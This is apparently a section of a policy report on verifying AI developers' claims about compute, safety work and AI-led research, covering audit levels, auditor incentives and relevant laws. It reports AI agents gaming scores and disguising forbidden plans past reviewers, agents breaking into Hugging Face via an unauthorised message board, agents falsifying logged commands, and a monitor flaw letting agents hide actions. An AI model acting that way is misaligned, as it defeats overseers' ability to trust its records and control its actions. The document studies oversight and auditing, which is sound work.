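1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks.
2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
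4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a stricter rater moved a quarter of the AL4 work down to AL3, the AL4 share would fall to 19.5%. If a more lenient rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the share would rise to more than 32%.

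Claude could give AI too much credit or too little. A transcript records everything an AI system did, but a researcher's idea in the shower or a conversation at lunch leaves no trace in Slack, so a rater working from documents may give AI too much. The rater may give it too little if people used AI and did not mention it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

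The index also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take one hour each while the other 74 take ten hours each. Claude would lead 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. An auditor should ask for three versions of the index, weighted by number of tasks, by working time and by compute.

In the same post, Anthropic came closer than other major developers to declaring a share of compute for safety. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, it devoted to safety work about 6% of its AI research and development compute, and about 12% of the compute for research driven by AI. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls both estimates conservative. They cover a single week and only part of the company's compute, so they don't show how much compute it uses for safety in a year.

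### What employees say about AI's contribution

A developer could also ask its staff how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed such a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

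The November assessment confirmed that self-reports can differ widely from other measures. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a faster company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

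METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI contributed mainly by helping them with the research, and less through fully autonomous work. This is compatible with the index, in which a person supervises even the work that Claude leads.

### Automated safety researchers

The August study by Chen and colleagues shows in more detail what AI can do in safety research. The researchers assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery of users. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, received a score and then tried again.

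For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, although both groups of agents had read the same human research.

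A declaration that "AI did this research" would be only partly right, because people chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, and the agents searched for methods within them. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some safety training, so Sonnet 5 should not be credited with all of the 65%.

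An AI monitor examined records of 1,601 attempts by the agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed some cheating. If it caught only half, the true rate would be nearly 5%. An outsider could measure the share it catches by planting known examples of cheating among the records and counting how many it finds.

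### Logs and human ratings

Some of the study's safeguards would suit any developer that makes claims about work done by machines. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in writing, and the system froze the description so that nobody could change it after seeing the result. A monitor compared the description with the code and approved only that exact version. The system also kept a snapshot of the code for every posted result.

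With these records, an outsider could repeat the work cheaply. Training all 1,601 methods again would take about 800 chip-hours, or $1,600 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of testing the models. A successful repetition would show that a method works, but not who thought of it. The method would work just as well if an employee had given an agent a useful hint in the tenth hour. To check who contributed what, the outsider would need every human message to the agents, the full transcripts, and a history of who edited and approved the code, all timestamped.

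Anthropic may already have much of this for its everyday research. It says that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and that an online monitor checks all their actions. An auditor could sample tasks from the monitor's logs as well as from Slack, because the logs would include work that nobody had discussed.

As in the audit of safety compute, two people should then separately classify a random sample of tasks without seeing the original ratings. They would need each task's original instruction, transcript and final result, and a rule for distinguishing close direction from general supervision. For example, they could count how often a person corrected the agent and note whether the corrections changed the approach or only fixed details. With 400 tasks, a result of 26% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

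The raters should also interview the employee responsible for each of perhaps 50 tasks soon after the work is done, as the DCAA does. They could ask who identified the problem, which suggestions the employee rejected and what would have happened if the agent had worked alone. Employees would be prone to the same optimism as in the Slack polls, but they can answer questions about a particular task from last week more accurately than a question about their overall productivity. The raters could also check the answers against the transcript.

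## What auditors can see, and who pays them

Raters can compare an employee's account with a transcript only if the developer lets them read the transcript. Otherwise, they have to rely on what the developer publishes, which is rarely enough.

### Checking claims from public documents

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) assessed whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model makers, using only the information released with each claim. Using a six-field rubric, it found that only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others mostly failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had described the test procedure incompletely, or outsiders could not access the test materials. For example, to check a claim that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, a reader would need the requests, the model's settings and the rule for what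 counts as a refusal.

Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, and a different rubric would probably give a different figure. The study measures only whether readers can check a claim, so the other 79% could all be true.

*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, rated 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports on a three-point scale. It found 38.1% of them well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. The two studies use different standards, so their percentages are not comparable.

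Readers of the model card cannot check its figure of 370,000 GPU hours either. Declarations about safety staff or safety compute are usually even harder to check.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits that use confidential information. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on what the company says.

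| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model from outside; written statements; organisation chart; interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; compute allocation records; decision records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; full compute accounting; any employee; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
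| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; tests of the chips; unannounced visits by several audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor has to take most statements about compute on trust. The auditor could say that a headcount of 200 safety staff matches the organisation chart, but not that those people spend their time on safety. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing a model produced no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

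At AAL-2, the auditor sees compute allocation records and could begin to check the declared share of compute used for safety by reclassifying a sample of jobs. Interviews would show whether sampled employees do the work their titles suggest. The auditor could also repeat some of the developer's safety tests and confirm that the developer followed its own rules before a release. But the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and would miss a training run that is missing from the records.

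AAL-3 is the lowest level at which an auditor could conclude that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. It depends on the compute accounting and proofs of training described earlier, which are not ready for use at this scale. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if a well-resourced company tried hard to cheat, and should cover even fairly small hidden runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if investment began soon.

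They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if companies followed this advice. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and a company that insures AI risks.

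### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the result. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth.

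They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss anything the company did not think to look for. After the investigators pointed out these limits, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could test a developer's list of training runs in the same way, by checking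 whether each charge on the compute provider's invoices appears in the list.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but an auditor who relies on logs of AI work has to consider that the AI system may have falsified them without the company's knowledge.

This investigation does not fit neatly into one assurance level. The investigators saw more raw evidence than AAL-1 requires, but had less time and a narrower task. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the range of dates. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves, and they had no access to the main model involved. According to The Decoder, METR had said a full investigation of such an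 incident could take weeks or months.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. That amount is within the estimated cost range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

METR received no fee but still had a conflict of interest. It needs good relations with developers because no company has to let it in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been different without that worry.

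### Using AI to read the evidence

The $400,000 paid for AI agents that read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system process its confidential data.

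Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on transcripts that people had labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases in which an agent cheated on a task and about 80% of cases in which one hid its abilities.

Suppose agents hid their abilities in 50 of 1,300 transcripts. At these rates, the AI auditor would catch 40 of them, miss ten, and wrongly flag about 62 other transcripts. People would have to read about 100 flagged transcripts to find the 40.

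Hall and Thompson conclude that such models are more useful for estimating how common a behaviour is than for finding every case. If an auditor knows the error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an AI auditor flags 80% of the transcripts it should flag and 5% of the rest. If it flags 10% of all transcripts, the true share is about (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. The same correction could make it less work to estimate how much of a developer's compute goes to safety work, if people first label enough jobs to measure the error rates. An estimate of the overall share isn't enough to find one hidden training run.

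### When the audited firm chooses and pays

When a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the firm can hire someone else next year. Paying the fee in advance, whatever the findings, doesn't remove that reason if the auditor hopes for more work.

The best evidence on the problem comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules already limited how many plants a team could audit and barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

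Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A very cheap audit of an AI developer should raise the same suspicion. If AAL-2 work costs $1 million, a firm that offers it for $100,000 may be issuing a certificate after doing little of the work.

The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which the researchers assigned at random to a new system:

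- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

In the ordinary system, 29% of the readings the engineers checked falsely showed a plant meeting the standard, often with a figure just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two systems gave a similar result. This suggests that the improvement came from the new incentives changing how auditors behaved, not from hiring more honest firms.

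Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. This was probably because they expected more accurate reports to reach the regulator, which could fine them or cut off their electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

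### How far Gujarat's results apply to AI

AI developers have the same basic incentive, and the false readings just below the limit resemble a compute declaration of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But nobody has measured how often AI auditors report falsely, so we can't compare their rate with the 29%.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and perhaps ten developers need auditing. A developer facing four possible auditors could prepare for all four. Auditors would also depend heavily on each client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often consider it too much for a firm to get 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client, but an auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each.

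Expert auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A random draw might send specialists in biological weapons to check a compute log. A regulator could avoid this by drawing from a separate list for each specialism, though some lists might contain only one or two names.

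Back-checks should transfer best to declarations about facts. A second team could recalculate training compute from the same logs, reclassify 20% of the sampled safety jobs or interview some of the same employees again, and two competent teams should get similar answers. Teams judging whether a model is safe might disagree in good faith, and paying them according to how closely they agreed would encourage them to copy each other.

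Paying auditors centrally doesn't require a large pool of them and could begin sooner. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from a source other than the audited company for audits at AAL-3 and above. For example, developers could pay a levy into a fund controlled by a regulator or independent board. Ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost about $10 million, which is little compared with what leading developers spend on compute. Auditors such as METR could also use the fund to buy compute instead of accepting free credits from the company they are examining.

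### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private, independent verification organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and certified developers would have some protection from lawsuits. A verification organisation that failed to enforce the standards could lose its licence.

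Freedman argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to do with them. Supporters expect competing organisations to develop better tests than a single government office would. Brundage and colleagues also favour a private auditing profession, partly because governments may lack the experts and speed to do all the work themselves. They would add a non-profit body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

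In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl replies that competition would reward auditors for being quick, cheap and undemanding. He compares them to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified the agencies, but a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Even large failures may cost an auditor little. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of only $745,000.

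The Decoder reports that Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand serious audits to protect themselves. Scholl doubts that all customers will. The buyer of a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire might destroy the buyer's own property. But some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly regulated product with more features, especially if other people would bear most of the harm.

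Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors under the new system could not compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate, which partly meets his objection. Paying for accuracy works only where someone can measure it. Licensed private auditors therefore seem a reasonable way to check how much compute a developer used or who did its safety work, if someone other than the developer assigns and pays them. Scholl's objection is stronger for certificates that a model is safe, because an error might stay hidden until something goes badly wrong, and the certificate would meanwhile protect the developer in court.

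### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and had given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of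 speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. All three said the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

When OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

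Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the leak in public. But if employees don't know what they may tell an auditor, the careful ones will say very little. The company could reduce this problem by agreeing with the auditor in writing which subjects employees may discuss, and by telling the auditor about any disciplinary case that arises from an interview.

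### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to what the companies' own risk teams have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that their company laptops never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed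 from it.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what Anthropic cannot publish but can show to evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Amodei has said that Anthropic may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

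OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.
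- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks involves checking how much compute OpenAI used, how much of it went to safety, or who did the work. An assessor might come across relevant records, but would need a broader contract to draw a conclusion from them.

The terms have also drawn criticism. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's assessors may interview and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that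 none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That seems right on the published terms, since an employee does not normally need permission to ask a colleague a question.

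Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but that those who share an office and Friday drinks with staff find it hard to criticise them. To reduce this problem, auditors could work on site for a few months and then hand over to a different team, a rotation the Gujarat rules also tried to ensure. But there are so few qualified people that the teams would soon have to return to the same companies.

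### Protecting trade secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, so the concern is reasonable even if everyone behaves well.

On-site review is the simplest protection. The auditor reads records on the developer's premises, using a computer that stays there, and takes away only notes that the developer has checked for secrets. But if the developer supplies the computer, it may be able to see which files the auditor opens and use this to prepare its answers. An independent technician could set up the machine so that the developer cannot watch.

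Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that may see both sides' confidential data but takes no part in decisions that the data could influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean teams for AI audits, and dividing each audit so that nobody on the team sees everything. One person might check the compute logs without seeing the model's design, while another reads research plans without learning the size of the cluster.

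A neutral data custodian could go further when the evidence belongs to several companies. The custodian might be an accounting firm or a public body with no stake in the result. The process could work like this:

1. Each day, the developer, its compute provider and its payroll company send the custodian a digital fingerprint of their records. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered a record.
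2. When an audit begins, each company gives the custodian the records for the relevant period, and the custodian checks them against the fingerprints.
3. The custodian matches the records, for example by linking each large job to an invoice and to the employer of the person who started it.
4. The auditor receives the totals and any mismatches, and must give a reason for requesting anything more.

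In the earlier example of the ten-person company, the custodian could tell the auditor that another organisation paid 90% of the rent and employed the engineers who ran the jobs. The auditor would not need to see the compute provider's customer list or the laboratory's salaries. The fingerprints would expose later changes to the records, but not records that were false from the start or that nobody handed over. Because its store of data would attract thieves, the custodian should delete the records soon after each audit.

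A developer may still refuse to hand over a record. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should then do as financial auditors do and draw adverse inferences if the company gives no adequate reason. They also say someone independent should settle disputes. The same person could decide on redactions. The auditor's public report would then give the number of redactions, the reason for each and whether any affected the conclusion.

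## Legal powers to obtain records and punish false declarations

If a developer refuses to hand over a record, an auditor who works by invitation can do little more than report the refusal. Some public authorities can demand the record and punish a developer that lies about it. Their powers come partly from new AI laws and partly from much older fraud laws, which often cover more kinds of false statement.

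### Demands for records

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to Erben and colleagues, the documentation must include the compute used, the training time and details of the training process. Most providers below the systemic-risk threshold must keep this documentation too. The Commission can therefore obtain the inputs to both compute estimates without first showing that a declaration is wrong.

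Under Article 91, the Commission can ask about more than amounts. It could ask who paid for the chips, whose engineers ran the jobs and who received the weights, because it needs to know which company is the model's provider. But it can ask only the provider, so a bank, a staffing agency or an independent compute provider does not have to answer.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request online access to the model or access to its source code. The experts could compare the model's benchmark scores with its declared compute, but they would learn little from the finished model about who employed the engineers who trained it.

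US authorities rely mainly on subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify it. But California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates no inspectors and no specific right to see compute logs, so the state's Attorney General would have to use the general investigative power that California gives to heads of departments. Two federal agencies can issue similar demands: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors.

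These powers are broad. In 1950 the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to check that nobody is breaking the law, if its demand is relevant and specific enough. Unlike the Commission's requests, a subpoena can also go to a bank or a compute provider. But the recipient can contest it in court, which may take months.

Records may be lost in the meantime. Developers that redact the safety documents they publish under SB 53 must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act sets no such period for compute logs or time records. Deleting those records is a crime if done to obstruct a federal investigation, but usually not if done years earlier to save storage space.

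### Laws about audits

Illinois is the first US state to require developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers above California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

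The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's publications. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the ordinary system.

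The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. A transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk, so the auditor could test a statement about who did that work. The Act does not require the auditor to verify total training compute or the share of compute used for safety.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Attorney General also receives the redacted version, but might be able to obtain the rest by subpoena. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit at $1 million or more, so paying the first penalty might cost no more than complying.

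California has regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains several rules that would help somebody checking a declaration later:

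- auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years
- their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had
- they may not audit work that they designed or carried out themselves
- they may not assign a person who had a responsible role in the audited work at the company within the past 12 months

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer later still has a reason to be lenient.

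SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day in September 2026, resembles Freedman's proposal for licensed private verifiers. A state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, and it can consider suspending one for material misrepresentations or conflicts of interest. But no developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued a developer, an audit would be relevant evidence but would not decide the case, so developers get less legal protection than Freedman wanted.

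*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) expects the two California laws to lead to audit requirements, but neither law currently gives outsiders a right to see a developer's compute logs.

### False statements under AI laws

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue also must not misstate whether they follow their published safety framework.

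Suppose a large developer reports that an outside organisation tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, when its own staff ran the tests. The ban probably covers this statement because it concerns the management of catastrophic risk, as well as who did the work. The ban probably does not cover a false compute figure in a model card, because the figure does not describe a risk. A false claim that 20% of compute goes to safety is harder to classify. A court might treat it as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but the developer could reply that most of the safety work concerned ordinary harms, such as offensive answers.

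A developer that understates its compute can still face a penalty for failing to publish a transparency report. If its true total is above 10^26 operations, not publishing the report breaks the law, whatever compute the developer declared.

SB 53's penalty applies only to developers above the revenue threshold. A small developer that trains a very large model must still obey the ban on false statements, but the law provides no fine if it doesn't. For large developers, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Legislators had reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly.

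New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act bans false statements much as California's law does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both the Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can enforce parts of the Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

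New York and Illinois also require large developers to declare their owners. New York's requirement applies to privately or closely held companies, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. In Illinois, a private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, while a developer with a publicly traded parent needs to list only owners of 50% or more.

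Illinois can charge a developer $1,000 a day for leaving false information in this statement. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the same daily amount for failing to file in New York. A year of penalties at this rate would total $365,000, about 0.1% of the rent for the ten-person company's training run.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on models or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request under Article 91. If the Commission asks who did the work, it can therefore fine the provider for a false answer, which is a good reason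 to include the question in routine requests.

### General laws against fraud

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before the federal government. The law covers false statements about how much compute was used and about who did the work, but not those made in a blog post or a filing with California. It may also not cover letters to individual senators, because in Congress it applies mainly to administrative matters and authorised investigations.

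US export regulations forbid making false statements to BIS through another person, so a chip buyer that lies to a seller in an end-user statement may break them. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. Suppose a developer bills a government agency $1 million for tests by outside experts, when its own junior staff ran them. If the whole $1 million counted as the government's loss, the developer could owe $3 million, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000–28,000 for each false invoice. It would be liable only if the testers' identity mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

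The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead customers about something that affects their decisions. A false claim that outsiders tested a model could qualify if customers chose the model because of it. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each later breach of the order.

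| Law | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty | False statements it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26; fines only above $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Who managed or assessed catastrophic risk; probably not compute alone |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
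| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | Attorney General; state emergency agency for ownership statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for ownership statements | Much as in California, plus the list of owners |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Amounts and performers, if the Commission asked |
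| US false-statement law | Anyone | Federal prosecutors | Usually 5 years in prison; fines of $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for an organisation | Amounts and performers, in federal matters |
| False Claims Act | Anyone who claims federal money | Justice Department; private whistleblowers | Three times the loss, plus a penalty per claim | Amounts and performers, if they affect payment |
| FTC Act | Most businesses | FTC | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 per breach | Amounts and performers, if they affect customers |
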